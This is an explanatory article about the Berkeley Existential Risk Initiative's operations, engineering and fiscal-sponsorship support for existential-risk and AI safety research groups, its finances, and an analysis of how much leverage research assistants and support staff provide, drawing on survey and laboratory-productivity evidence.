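# Research assistants and operations support for existential-risk researchers: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the case for leverage

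## What BERI is and what it does for university research groups

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that provides staff, engineers, purchasing and administrative help to research groups working on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Most of the groups belong to universities. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017. In its first year BERI helped only people working on AI safety, because its leaders had experience in that field. Donors fund the service, which is free to the university groups.

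BERI mostly supplies operations support, which includes the hiring, payments, purchasing, travel, events, contracts and compliance that keep research running. It also hires research assistants, who help a particular researcher with research tasks such as rerunning a published experiment. A personal or executive assistant instead handles a researcher's calendar, correspondence and errands. Job titles often don't distinguish the two roles clearly, so the tasks are a better guide.

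### Why a group with money still needs help

A university group can have funds but be unable to spend them quickly. The university is the legal employer and buyer, so a new contractor or an unusual purchase has to go through its personnel and procurement offices, and its administrators work only during office hours. BERI's first two cases came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a UC Berkeley group led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

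CHAI held its first conference in 2017, at short notice and partly outside working hours. Berkeley's staff were not available to help set it up, so BERI hired an event coordinator. Gianna Kone, Russell's administrator at the university, wrote that the coordinator "was able to be there when nobody else could be". BERI also lent CHAI a contractor to work on its website, which a student, Smitha Milli, had built and maintained, while CHAI tried to hire its own web developer through the university. He usually finished a change the same day someone emailed him about it and, by Milli's account, needed almost no oversight.

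Both stories come from BERI's 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. BERI chose the testimonials to support its request for money, so they are weak evidence of how well its help works in general. They are better evidence that the gap existed, because Kone worked for the university and was describing what its own staff could not do.

BERI said that a tiny charity could step in mostly because of its size. It could try several contractors on short jobs before committing to one, make spending decisions fast, and fund most things without restriction. The proposal also includes an argument about careers, which explains the engineering help better than speed does. Young academics earn credit mainly for written research, so tidying a software package or reproducing someone else's result does little for them. A contractor who wants a job in industry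 can show employers that kind of finished product, so someone without a university post may be better suited to these tasks.

University procedures are slow partly because they include checks on whom the university pays and for what, so a charity that bypasses them has to do those checks itself.

### The 2017 proposal

BERI asked for $403,890 to last eighteen months, with $162,490 for its core staff and $241,400 for contractors who would work with CHAI. A possible further $245,810 would have bought more work from many of the same contractors, for CHAI or for other researchers. At the time BERI had about $50,000, counting pledges and a $5,000 loan. Its staff consisted of a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. It wanted all the funding up front because it could not otherwise promise contractors even a year of work. Open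 Philanthropy granted the $403,890 in July 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

The proposal had six contract roles for CHAI, roughly in order of priority:

| Role | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | Releasing CHAI's software as open source, reproducing published AI results in a form CHAI could use, turning theoretical algorithms into working programs and measuring how efficient they are |
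| Special projects | Sporadic jobs, such as researching design firms or ergonomic desks |
| Event coordinator | Venues, registration and on-site logistics in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| LaTeX typesetter | Formatting papers in LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematical writing |
| Python developer | Resolving conflicts between software packages and reviewing code |
| Illustrator | Clean graphics for papers and talks |

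A typesetter or illustrator takes over work that a researcher would otherwise have done, perhaps badly. But an engineer who implements an algorithm that existed only on paper may be doing work that nobody in the group would have got round to.

With enough money, BERI also hoped to offer office snacks, travel booking, grants for visiting researchers and, in general, any amenity that a company might provide to make its staff more productive. It hoped that this help would also motivate researchers by showing them that someone believed in their work. Such an effect on motivation would be separate from the time saved, and harder to measure.

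### One request, from message to contractor

Suppose a doctoral student at CHAI cannot get two Python packages to run together. The student describes the problem to BERI, and they discuss whether BERI could solve it. Under the 2017 rules, the executive director would then vet the task, in consultation with BERI's advisers, for impact and replaceability. Impact is how much the task matters for reducing existential risk, and replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do it about as well without BERI. If the department's own technician could fix the packages by Friday, BERI would have little reason to take the job on.

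If BERI approves a task, it finds a contractor and starts them on a small project, typically for two months. It offers larger work, which demands more training and more of the researchers' attention, only after this trial. BERI expected to try a few people per role before finding a good one, and it budgeted for several trial periods for each role. Once a contractor has settled in, the researcher can work with them directly, as CHAI's members did when they emailed the web developer, while BERI tracks the hours and pays the bill. Purchases are simpler because BERI only has to agree that the item is worth buying, and no trial is needed.

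BERI also planned to record each request, its reasons for accepting or refusing, and estimates of the hours it had saved researchers or the interruptions it had prevented. It intended to share these records with funders in confidence and keep them off its website. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often it refused requests, which makes it hard to judge how strict the vetting was.

### How groups apply and what they get

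CHAI and a few others came to BERI through personal contact. Until the COVID-19 pandemic, BERI worked with groups at UC Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. During the pandemic it invited applications for the first time, opening its free services to a wider set of university-affiliated groups and projects. It made further calls for applications in April 2021 and again in 2022 and 2023. Both research groups and individual academics could apply.

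BERI's offer changed little from year to year. Common examples in its July 2023 call were buying equipment, software and food, providing an Uber account for travel, and hiring experts to support the research. To qualify, the help had to be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". The Uber account, for instance, presumably spares visiting speakers from paying for rides and claiming the money back later.

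New groups enter through a trial programme. Cause IQ's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile drawn from tax filings, includes BERI's description of the trial programme as smaller and more exploratory than the main one, with a wider variety of academic groups. In 2023 the main programme served groups at UC Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, UMass Amherst, Stanford and Princeton. Open Philanthropy later gave $70,000 to let BERI take more groups into its 2024 cohort.

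In 2026, for example, BERI advertised a part-time job supporting research operations, publications and outreach at Jaime Fernández Fisac's Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton. The lab wanted an "executive research assistant", preferably with a background in robotics or AI. According to a forum post by BERI's current director, Elizabeth Cooper, BERI would hire the assistant for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. The first term was six months, or roughly $9,000 to $13,000 in wages. Any extension depended on successful fundraising, so BERI's help with hiring did not guarantee funding beyond the first term.

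### Engineers on the payroll

Machine learning engineering, the first item on the 2017 list, became a regular part of BERI's work. In November 2021 BERI advertised for a machine learning software engineer on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. That year Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, gave BERI $1,596,000 for many purposes. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists a "machine learning research engineer program" and the CHAI collaboration among them.

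BERI's tax filing for 2023, reproduced in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, lists two full-time machine learning engineers, with total pay of $182,185 and $150,987. Both earned more than the executive director, who received $141,933. The best-paid employee, at $204,787, was a senior policy analyst. The filing does not show which research groups these people worked with, so it is unclear how much of the engineers' time went to CHAI. Funding for the CHAI collaboration continued, including $365,000 in 2024 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

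The engineers and analysts BERI employs at these salaries are skilled researchers, unlike a typesetter on an hourly contract. A university would have trouble hiring them on its own pay scales or at short notice. The value of the arrangement depends as much on what they produce as on whose time they save.

### Fiscal sponsorship and the MATS programme

University groups are covered by their university's legal status, but many new projects have no legal body of their own. BERI serves some of these projects through fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity holds a project's money and carries its legal duties. In the fullest version, which lawyers call Model A, the project operates inside the sponsor, and its assets, debts and obligations belong to the sponsor, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsor* explains. In a looser version, Model C, a separate person or organisation runs the project, receives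 grants from the sponsor and files its own taxes.

The sponsor handles tax filings and financial reports, and sometimes payroll, personnel and insurance. It may charge a fee. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a sponsor that fails to oversee a project properly can lose its own tax-exempt status if the project does something the law forbids charities to do. BERI takes on no comparable risk when it buys a research group a computer.

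BERI's largest known case is MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. It began as a collaboration between BERI and a Stanford student and faculty initiative on existential risks, and the first grants from Open Philanthropy totalled $195,000 for a two-month programme. According to Open Philanthropy, BERI received $1,008,127 for the second cohort (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*) and $2,047,268 for the third. Two later Open Philanthropy grants totalled $2,641,368. In 2023, BERI spent $3,722,621 on MATS, more than half of its total spending, and had the programme's two co-directors on its payroll.

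MATS then became an independent charity. MATS's *Financial Transparency* dates BERI's sponsorship to before 2024 and lists $1.5 million from BERI during 2024 and another $450,000 in March 2025. Donors had probably given BERI this money for MATS. MATS's independence is a good outcome for a sponsor, since BERI held the money and employment contracts while the programme was too young to do so, and the programme left when it could manage alone. Because BERI's budget in those years included money for MATS, it is a poor measure of how much help university groups were getting.

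### Leadership, scale and money

Critch first ran BERI as a volunteer alongside a full-time research job, and wanted to spend no more than a day a week on it. Critch was still board chair and president in the 2024 tax filing, according to Siviq's *Andrew Critch*. Sawyer Bernath, who had managed production at a robotics company, took over as executive director in 2019 or 2020. The profile *Sawyer Bernath* from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation on whose board Bernath sits, dates the term from 2019 to 2024, while EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* gives 2020 as the start. Cooper was deputy director when she began a visiting post at Cambridge in March 2024, according to CSER's *Elizabeth Cooper*. Bernath still signed BERI's tax filing as executive director on 11 November 2024, and Cause IQ listed an Elizabeth in that position by early March 2025, so Cooper took over between those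 dates.

The number of groups grew quickly under both. BERI had 14 university collaborations when it surveyed its collaborators in January 2022, and 37 by January 2024. BERI reported that it had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year, while its full-time core staff grew from one person to two. Cooper puts the 2026 total at more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. That count may include sponsored projects as well as university groups, so part of the increase could come from a change in what BERI counts.

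BERI's accounts, as Siviq reproduces them, follow a less steady path:

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8.28 | 0.67 |
| 2018 | 1.67 | 3.84 |
| 2019 | 0.86 | 3.51 |
| 2020 | 1.95 | 2.80 |
| 2021 | 2.80 | 2.45 |
| 2022 | 6.86 | 3.43 |
| 2023 | 7.27 | 6.95 |
| 2024 | 5.76 | 7.57 |

The 2017 peak comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave about $5 million for BERI's grants to other organisations, a programme it has since discontinued. BERI had spent about $10.8 million in total by the end of 2020, but in April 2021 it put its administrative and operational support for university groups at just over $2 million. Dividing BERI's early budget by the number of researchers it helped therefore greatly overstates the cost per researcher.

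Tallinn was also the largest donor overall up to July 2022, giving more than $7 million to Open Philanthropy's more than $3.3 million. This is hard to see in the tax filings because large donors often give through intermediaries. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also passed on Coefficient Giving's money to MATS, is the biggest payer in Grantable's list, at $12.9 million from 2020 to 2024.

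According to its 2023 accounts, BERI had 30 employees and spent $2.1 million on salaries and benefits, nearly $1.6 million on travel and about $430,000 on premises. All of these figures include MATS. Management costs were about 11 percent of spending, but more than half of that was grant money that BERI returned. Excluding the returned money, the share was about 5 percent. This is low for an organisation whose product is administration, though the accounts will list many of the people who do administrative work for research groups under programmes.

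Cooper wrote that BERI "exceeded $8.26M in grants" in 2025, without specifying whether BERI received or paid out that money. BERI probably received it, since in 2023 it took in $6.9 million in contributions and grants and paid out only about $850,000 in grants of its own.

Growth has put some strain on BERI's own administration. According to Cause IQ, California's charity register listed BERI as delinquent in early March 2025, a status that bars a charity from operating or raising money in the state. Late or missing paperwork is the usual cause, and BERI kept its federal tax exemption. The listing is still awkward for BERI because it handles compliance work for others. In 2026 Cooper advertised for a deputy director who would eventually succeed her, at $110,000 to $150,000 a year, and said the role covered what would be five or six jobs at a larger organisation.

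## The argument that an assistant's hours become a researcher's hours

*The high impact PA*, published in July 2012 by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, gives the simplest form of the case for assisting a researcher. The article is for people who think a research topic is among the most important for humanity. If they care more about the result than the credit, it doesn't matter who does the research. They are unlikely to become the best researcher in the field, and doing so would take decades, but they could become the best researcher's personal assistant (PA) now. An assistant who takes over an hour of scheduling, shopping or tax returns gives the researcher another hour for research: "one of your hours becomes one more hour spent by the best researcher". An academic in the same field could similarly take over the researcher's teaching.

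The argument passes quickly over whether an hour of an assistant's work saves the researcher an hour, and whether the researcher then spends that hour on research. An assistant might spend a whole afternoon on a tax return that the researcher would have finished in an hour. 80,000 Hours qualified the argument slightly, saying that with the right person "at least some" of the time saved would go into research, but it gave no example of anyone who had tried this.

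80,000 Hours claims that each hour a helper works gives a researcher one more hour. BERI made a looser claim in its 2017 proposal. It wrote of reducing barriers to research, boosting productivity and speeding up researchers' work, but did not say how many hours a researcher would gain from each hour of help.

### Five premises and a formula

To show that helping beats working alone, the argument needs five premises:

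1. Help frees more of the researcher's time than supervising it costs.
2. The freed time goes into research.
3. The extra research hours are worth nearly as much as the researcher's average hour.
4. The researcher's hour is worth much more than the helper's.
5. It is possible to pick the right researcher in advance.

They fit into a simple formula for leverage, the value a helper adds through someone else's work compared with the best alternative use of the same time:

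**leverage = conversion rate × share of freed time spent on research × value of the researcher's extra hour relative to the helper's own best hour**

The conversion rate is the number of researcher hours that one hour of help frees, minus the time spent on supervision. The last factor depends on premises 3 and 4 together, because an extra hour of the researcher's time can be worth less than the researcher's average hour and still far more than the helper's. Nobody knows the size of this factor when choosing a researcher, so it has to be an expected value. Helping beats the alternative when the product of the factors exceeds 1.

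Suppose an assistant works 40 hours a week and saves a researcher 10 hours, but the researcher spends 2 hours on supervision. The net gain is 8 hours, a conversion rate of 0.2. If 70 percent of the gain goes into research, the researcher does 5.6 extra hours of research a week, or 0.14 for each hour the assistant works. The arrangement breaks even if an extra hour of research is worth about 7 hours of the assistant's time (1 ÷ 0.14).

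### How much time help frees

To delegate a task, a researcher has to explain it, answer questions and check the result, so it can be quicker to do a small or unusual job alone. Some tasks are also hard to hand over. Rockwell complained in *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (2009) that many online grant systems require the lead researcher to log in personally, even to enter routine information.

Rockwell was reporting on a survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of US agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce the paperwork for federal grants. In 2005 the FDP invited 23,325 grant-holding academics to take part, and 6,081 gave valid responses. On average, they said administration took 42 percent of their time for federal projects, and 97 percent thought staff could do some of this work. Rockwell added that the staff would need to be highly trained project managers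 who knew the research area, rather than secretaries. With such help, 65 percent of respondents expected to gain at least three or four research hours a week, and 20 percent expected seven or more.

The FDP repeated the survey in 2012. Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014), in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, analysed 13,453 responses, about a quarter of the people invited, and again found an average of 42 percent. More than a third of that was proposal writing, which can contribute to the research itself. Respondents thought adequate help would cut their administrative time by about 27 percent, or roughly four hours a week according to the report's summary and just over five according to its main text. But about 30 percent expected to gain two hours or less, and another 30 percent expected nine or more.

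These figures are guesses by people who chose to answer a survey about paperwork, run for an organisation that aims to reduce it. They may also apply poorly to existential-risk research, because a third of the 2012 respondents worked in biology or biomedicine, and the most time-consuming requirements concerned experiments on animals and people. Expected savings ranged from about two hours a week for researchers with the lightest administrative loads to six for those with the heaviest, and a theorist or machine learning researcher is probably nearer the low end.

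Even so, the burden has persisted. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports the 2018 survey result as 44.3 percent, or about 12 hours a week. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) still relies on the FDP's estimates and describes a regulatory load that has kept growing.

The 12-hour figure sets a rough ceiling on the conversion rate. Even if a full-time assistant to one researcher took over every hour of this work, which is impossible in practice, the rate would be only 0.3. Including travel, correspondence and errands would raise the ceiling, but a typical academic would have to spend a great deal of time on them for it to reach 1.

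One way around this is to hire an assistant for fewer hours. If an assistant could free five hours by working ten, the conversion rate would be 0.5, and the researcher's extra hour would have to be worth only two or three of the assistant's. Part-time jobs like the ten-hour post that BERI advertised at Princeton may therefore free more of a researcher's time per hour worked than full-time ones. But hiring and training take time whatever the length of the job, so very short jobs can lose this advantage. BERI can save the researcher some of that time by finding and trying out the contractor itself.

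Another way is to serve several people at once, since one person who organises a workshop can spare a dozen others from doing parts of it. 80,000 Hours claimed in its podcast notes that Tanya Singh, executive assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, saved him hours every week and, by helping to manage the institute, freed more than an hour of other staff time for each hour worked. The notes promote this kind of career and do not explain how anyone measured the time, so they are weak evidence. Still, saving more than an hour per hour worked is much easier to believe of someone who helps a whole institute than of one researcher's assistant.

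80,000 Hours later gave a far lower figure for individual assistants. Its career review *Become an executive assistant for someone doing especially high-impact work* estimates that a highly talented assistant can make someone 10 percent more productive, "or perhaps more". If the two work similar hours, each hour of help adds a tenth of an hour's worth of the researcher's output. The review is based on what 80,000 Hours calls a shallow investigation.

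### What researchers do with the freed time

A researcher who gains a free afternoon might spend it on research, committee work or old emails, or might go home early. The FDP has some evidence from the mid-1990s, when it asked over 2,500 academics how they had used the time saved by more flexible federal grant rules. Schneider and colleagues recount that 90 percent of the time went to scholarly activity, and 73 percent of that went directly into research. That is about 66 percent of all the time saved, close to the 70 percent in the invented example.

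The academics were estimating their own behaviour, and some commented that other administrative duties would probably absorb much of the time saved. An assistant might protect more of that time for research than new rules would, because an assistant can take on the next form as well as the current one. But a researcher with an assistant may also feel able to accept more invitations and responsibilities.

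Freed time can be useful even if it doesn't go directly into research. Smitha Milli, the student whose website work BERI took over, told BERI that this left more attention for developing expertise in AI and AI safety. For a doctoral student, a year of such learning may be worth more than a slightly earlier paper. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that teaching sometimes makes academics better researchers, so taking it away could do some harm. The formula gives no value to learning, teaching or rest, which is too low for a real decision.

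### Whether an extra hour is as good as the average one

A researcher short of time will normally work on the best ideas first, so an extra hour may go to a weaker project. Hard thinking is also tiring, so an extra hour at the end of a long day may produce little. If a researcher's output grew with the square root of the hours worked, for instance, an extra hour would produce half as much as the average hour. In the earlier example, the researcher's average hour would then have to be worth about 14 of the assistant's instead of 7.

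The loss should be smaller for people who have little time for research than for those who already do it nearly all day. Respondents to the 2012 survey said that research, including its administration, took up about half of their working time. Someone who does 20 hours of research a week probably has more good ideas than they could pursue in another 5.6 hours.

The timing of the freed hours also matters. Removing ten six-minute interruptions saves an hour, but it may also give the researcher an unbroken morning in which to finish a proof. An hour saved this way could be worth more than the average hour. The FDP surveys asked how many hours people would gain but not how those hours would be distributed, so they can't show how common such gains are.

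### How much more a researcher's hour is worth

80,000 Hours assumed a very large gap between the best researcher and everybody else. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, offer a rough measure of the gap within ordinary university groups. They emailed 2,849 academics in British biology departments about the size of their research groups, and used the replies of 398 group leaders who had stayed at one university for five years. They then counted the papers that each leader had published in that time. The best-fitting line was:

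papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × number of other group members

A leader with no group would publish about 10 papers, and each additional member would add about 2. By this measure, the leader contributes roughly five times as much as an average member, which is less than the sevenfold gap required in the hypothetical assistant example.

The comparison could understate or overstate the leaders' advantage. Leaders spend much of their week on teaching and administration, so their advantage per hour of research could be nearer ten to one. But their papers had 9.3 authors on average, and the leaders were first or last author (the usual places for whoever led the work) on only about half of them. Some of the 10 papers must reflect brief contributions to other people's projects, and freeing the leader's time would not increase those in proportion. Counting papers also gives important and minor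 results equal weight. If a few researchers produce most of the important work, as 80,000 Hours supposed, the gap between them and an assistant could be far greater than five to one.

Rockwell's project managers who understand the science, and the engineers BERI hires, could often do useful research themselves. A more skilled helper should save the researcher more time per hour worked, but the helper's time is also worth more in other uses. A highly skilled assistant can therefore have less leverage than a competent one, even while saving the researcher more time.

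### Choosing the researcher

The 2012 article recommends finding the best researcher on the issue but gives no method for doing so. Research output varies enormously. In the British data, the number of papers over five years ranged from 0 to 177, and group size explained less than a fifth of the variation. A helper who picks well can therefore gain a lot, but a past record only partly predicts future work. Picking well is harder still for existential risk, because a much-cited researcher may be working on something that does nothing to reduce the risk, and it could take decades to find out.

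Uncertainty lowers the expected value of assisting a researcher, but the choice can still be a good one. If an assistant thinks a researcher's hour is equally likely to be worth 14 of the assistant's own hours or nothing, its expected value is 7 hours, just enough to break even in the example. Someone who plans to do their own research faces the same kind of uncertainty, usually with less of a track record to judge by. An assistant can also change employers more easily than a specialist can change fields.

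BERI has to make this judgement for its donors. In 2017 it said that it would treat collaborators' satisfaction as a useful proxy for success "to the extent that we trust our choice of collaborators". Researchers can confirm that they got good help, but their satisfaction isn't evidence that BERI helped the right people. Supporting many groups spreads the risk of a bad choice, but it also moves BERI away from the original argument, which relied on concentrating help on one exceptional person.

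### Better work as well as more hours

Matthew van der Merwe is one of the few people who have assisted an existential-risk researcher and put numbers on how much they helped. From 2018 to 2020 he was research assistant and project manager to the philosopher Toby Ord, who was writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. He estimated, "very roughly", that he freed 10 to 33 percent of Ord's time and added 5 to 25 percent to the book's impact. If the two worked similar hours, each hour of his work freed between a tenth and a third of an hour of Ord's, well short of one for one even with a capable assistant and a willing researcher. Van der Merwe was estimating his own contribution, and there is no matching figure from Ord.

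The formula does not account for the addition to the book's impact. Van der Merwe divided his influence into helping Ord make better decisions, such as whether to appear on a podcast, and helping carry out plans. Ord had already committed to the book when van der Merwe joined, so van der Merwe thought that most of his effect came from helping carry out plans, by improving the text, keeping to the schedule and promoting the book. Such help makes the hours Ord was going to work anyway more valuable. An assistant who persuaded a researcher to drop a bad project might also have a large effect without saving any time that month.

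Counting these gains requires adding a second term to the first. If the helper and the researcher work similar hours, a helper who improves all of the researcher's work by 10 percent adds the equivalent of a tenth of a research hour per hour of help. The improvement applies to the researcher's average hours, so it avoids the problem of extra hours being worth less.

The table compares the estimates. It assumes that the assistant and researcher work the same hours, except where it gives the assistant's hours, and that an extra research hour is as good as an average one. For van der Merwe's estimates, it also assumes that 70 percent of the freed time went into research. The last row further assumes that the book was Ord's only work, which makes the result too favourable.

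| Estimate | Research hours (or equivalent) gained per hour of help | How many of the helper's hours the researcher's hour must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2012 argument | 1 | 1 |
| Invented 40-hour assistant | 0.14 | 7 |
| 80,000 Hours, later 10 percent figure | 0.10 | 10 |
| Schneider and colleagues, five hours gained from a 40-hour assistant | 0.13 | 8 |
| Van der Merwe, time freed only | 0.07 to 0.23 | 4 to 14 |
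| Van der Merwe, time freed and a better book | 0.12 to 0.48 | 2 to 8 |

Van der Merwe's work looks about twice as good if we count the improvement to the book as well as the time saved. Tara Mac Aulay, a guest on an earlier episode of the podcast, objected on similar grounds to treating operations work mainly as a way to free other people's time. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Mac Aulay argued that a good operations person also finds and removes bottlenecks, so that an organisation can do "qualitatively different work". Some of that work would not otherwise have existed, and counting hours saved does not capture its value.

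### Support staff and output in laboratories

If helpers make research more productive, groups with more support staff should produce more or better work. Studies of laboratories can test this without anyone having to guess how many hours the helpers saved. The results are mixed. Cook and colleagues found that groups with more postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students published more papers, but found no such link for technicians. But the average group had only half a technician, so the study was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

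Conti and Liu (2015), in *Bringing the lab back in*, had better records, with complete staff lists from MIT's biology department for 1966 to 2000 that covered 119 laboratory heads and 5,694 members. They compared each laboratory's staff with its publications. Technicians again made no visible difference to the total number of papers, but laboratories with more technicians were more likely to publish in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, which Conti and Liu treated as a sign of a breakthrough. Postdoctoral researchers without their own fellowships added to the number of papers but not to the breakthroughs.

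The technicians may not have caused the breakthroughs, since a laboratory with a promising line of work can attract the money to hire them. A paper in a famous journal is also an imperfect sign of importance, and the study covers only one elite department in a science that depends on bench work. Biology technicians take part in experiments, so their job is closer to that of BERI's machine learning engineers than to that of someone who manages a calendar. The finding therefore gives some support to hiring technical staff for research groups, but little evidence about personal assistants. It is also a reason not to judge technical staff by the number of papers a group publishes, because the technicians' apparent contribution did not show up at all in Conti and Liu's paper counts.

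## Making projects possible, and the evidence that BERI does so

Support can save time on work that would have happened anyway, or make possible work that would not have happened otherwise. The leverage formula covers only the time saved.

Suppose a research group wants to hold a workshop that will take 200 hours of its members' time, even if an event coordinator does all the booking. If the group would have held the workshop anyway, the coordinator might save it 20 hours of booking. If it would otherwise have dropped the idea, the coordinator's contribution is the value of the workshop minus the value of what the members would have done with those 200 hours. A workshop as useful as 300 hours of their ordinary research would then give a net gain of 100 hours, five times the booking time saved in the first case. But a workshop worth only 150 hours would leave the group 50 hours worse off than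 if nobody had helped.

Making a project possible is therefore riskier than saving a researcher time. A researcher with 20 free hours can spend them on whatever looks best, and at worst wastes them. A weak project that goes ahead because help was available also uses up the time of everyone who takes part.

It is also hard to say how much credit the helper deserves. If the workshop needed a donor, a coordinator and a host, each can truthfully say it would not have happened without them, but adding up their claims would count the workshop three times. BERI sponsored the training programme MATS, holding its money and employing its directors, but another charity might have done the same. MATS acknowledges the sponsorship in its financial disclosures but does not discuss there whether the programme could have started some other way.

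Many cases fall between the two effects. A workshop held a year late loses some of its value, and in a fast-moving field it may lose most of it.

### What BERI's collaborators reported

The best evidence on how often BERI makes projects possible is a survey of the people it helps. In January 2022 BERI sent an anonymous questionnaire to 58 people, at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations. BERI mostly chose people it had helped recently, 47 of them in 2021, and added some who had worked closely with it earlier. Twenty-eight people replied.

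| What BERI asked about the respondent's projects | Average answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that would probably not have happened without BERI | 35% | 28 |
| Share that would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's time or effort | 54% | 28 |
| Share that BERI made slower or more difficult | 1% | 23 |

The 1 percent comes from one person, who put the share at 20 percent. The other 22 people who answered that question put it at zero. The first two averages add up to 89 percent, so roughly one project in nine would apparently have gone just as well without BERI.

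Respondents also wrote comments, most of them positive. One described "simple, straightforward help" with processes that were otherwise "incredibly painful or impossible". Another doubted they could have set up an organisation without BERI. A third said BERI needed very little administrative time from them.

Several people praised their contact at BERI for quick replies and good judgment. Much of this praise was probably for the same person, because BERI had only one full-time core employee at the time. That makes it weaker evidence of how well BERI would work with different staff.

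BERI published four answers to the question of what people disliked. One respondent found its advice "90% good" but thought they should sometimes have followed their own intuition instead. BERI removed this respondent's example because it would have identified them. Another, who lost access to BERI's help after leaving an organisation and had to move their operations elsewhere, would have liked BERI to support them for longer. The other two complained only that there wasn't more of BERI, or couldn't think of anything. BERI withheld one further comment because it could not be anonymised, and did not say whether it was favourable.

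### How far to trust the survey

The respondents were judging a free service that most of them presumably wanted to keep. Anonymity made criticism easier, but a member of a small group might still expect BERI to recognise a specific grievance as theirs.

Thirty of the 58 people did not reply, and BERI may have helped them less. Even if BERI had made none of their projects possible, the average across all 58 would be about 17 percent instead of 35, which is still a substantial share if the people who replied were right about their own projects.

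The people BERI surveyed may have misjudged which projects depended on its help, since they had to guess what they would have done without it and could easily forget that they might have found another way. BERI asked which projects would "probably" not have happened, but dropped that word from its headline result. If each of those projects had a 30 percent chance of going ahead anyway, the expected share that BERI made possible falls from 35 percent to about 25 percent.

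The averages also give each respondent equal weight, however many projects they had, as BERI pointed out. For example, one collaborator might have 20 projects, 2 of which BERI made possible, and another might have 2 projects, both of which depended on BERI. Their answers of 10 and 100 percent would average 55 percent, although BERI made possible only 4 of the 22 projects, or 18 percent. Equal weighting could instead understate BERI's share, and BERI did not publish the numbers needed to correct for it.

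A more basic problem is that a "project" could be anything from a conference to the purchase of a computer, and BERI did not ask how valuable any of them were. The 35 percent of projects could account for most of the value of BERI's help or very little of it. The 54 percent figure has a similar weakness, because a project that BERI sped up by an afternoon counts as much as one it sped up by a year. Because BERI surveyed only existing collaborators, the results don't cover the groups it turned away.

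Even so, the survey strongly suggests that BERI does more than save people a little paperwork. Its collaborators thought that a good part of what they did with its help depended on that help, and only one reported that it had got in the way. This fits what the university's administrator said in 2017 about gaps that Berkeley's staff could not fill. The survey cannot establish that the projects were worth doing.

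### The figures BERI planned to collect

In 2017, BERI promised funders confidential records that could have filled some of these gaps. The records were to cover researchers' satisfaction, estimates of hours saved and interruptions prevented, and the hours that BERI's contractors worked. Funders could have used them to estimate the conversion rate.

BERI also offered to track anything else funders wanted to know, as long as doing so didn't take too much of the researchers' time. This limit is sensible because researchers lose some of the benefit if they have to log every hour they save.

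BERI does not appear to have published any of these estimates since. Its *Transparency* page, which links to its accounts and annual reports, describes the 2020 to 2023 reports as including "qualitative summaries" of its activities. The 2020 and 2021 reports ended with predictions about BERI's activities in the following year, and early in 2024 BERI (2024) added a list of goals to make itself more accountable. Outsiders can use these predictions and goals to check whether BERI did what it expected to do, but they are less useful for finding out whether the researchers got more done.

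On its home page in 2026, BERI reports more than 150 collaborations, 550 people and $33 million in programme spending since 2017. The 550 people include staff, contractors and grant recipients as well as researchers, and the collaborations include sponsored projects. These figures measure how much BERI has done, but a support organisation could reach similar totals while saving researchers hardly any time.

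The 2022 survey is the closest public substitute for the planned measures. It is better in one respect, because a tally of hours saved would have left out the projects that depended on BERI. The ideal record would include both the survey and the planned measures, along with a later assessment of how the projects turned out.

### The cost of running a shared service

More is known about how BERI's own staff spend their time. Elizabeth Cooper, in *BERI is Hiring*, broke down twelve months of her work as deputy director in late 2024, when BERI was looking for someone to take over the role:

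| Type of work | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Direct support of university collaborations, such as check-in calls, hiring, payments and purchasing | 35% |
| General management and administration, including planning and preparing for board meetings | 23% |
| Finance, such as budgeting, credit card approvals and preparing for the annual audit | 15% |
| Everything else, including personnel matters, fundraising, special projects and travel | 14% |
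| External communications, such as the annual report and blog posts | 8% |
| Professional development | 5% |

Cooper spent nearly two hours on other things for every hour she spent directly on collaborations. Each hour of direct support would therefore have to save researchers almost three hours for them to gain as much time as she worked. That is plausible for a hiring round that a professor would otherwise have run, but less plausible for a reimbursement.

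The division makes the overhead look somewhat worse than it is. Approving a credit card purchase counts as finance, but it may be the help a research group asked for. Cooper also had a background in accounting and took on more of that work than BERI had planned. She thought a successor might spend as little as 5 percent of their time on finance.

More importantly, the records cover only one member of the core staff. The engineers, assistants and others whom BERI places in research groups do not help run BERI, so they presumably spend almost all their time working for the groups. Part of what looks like overhead in Cooper's week, such as budgeting and audits, allows BERI to employ them. Across BERI as a whole, the share of working time spent supporting researchers must be well above 35 percent, though BERI has not published a figure.

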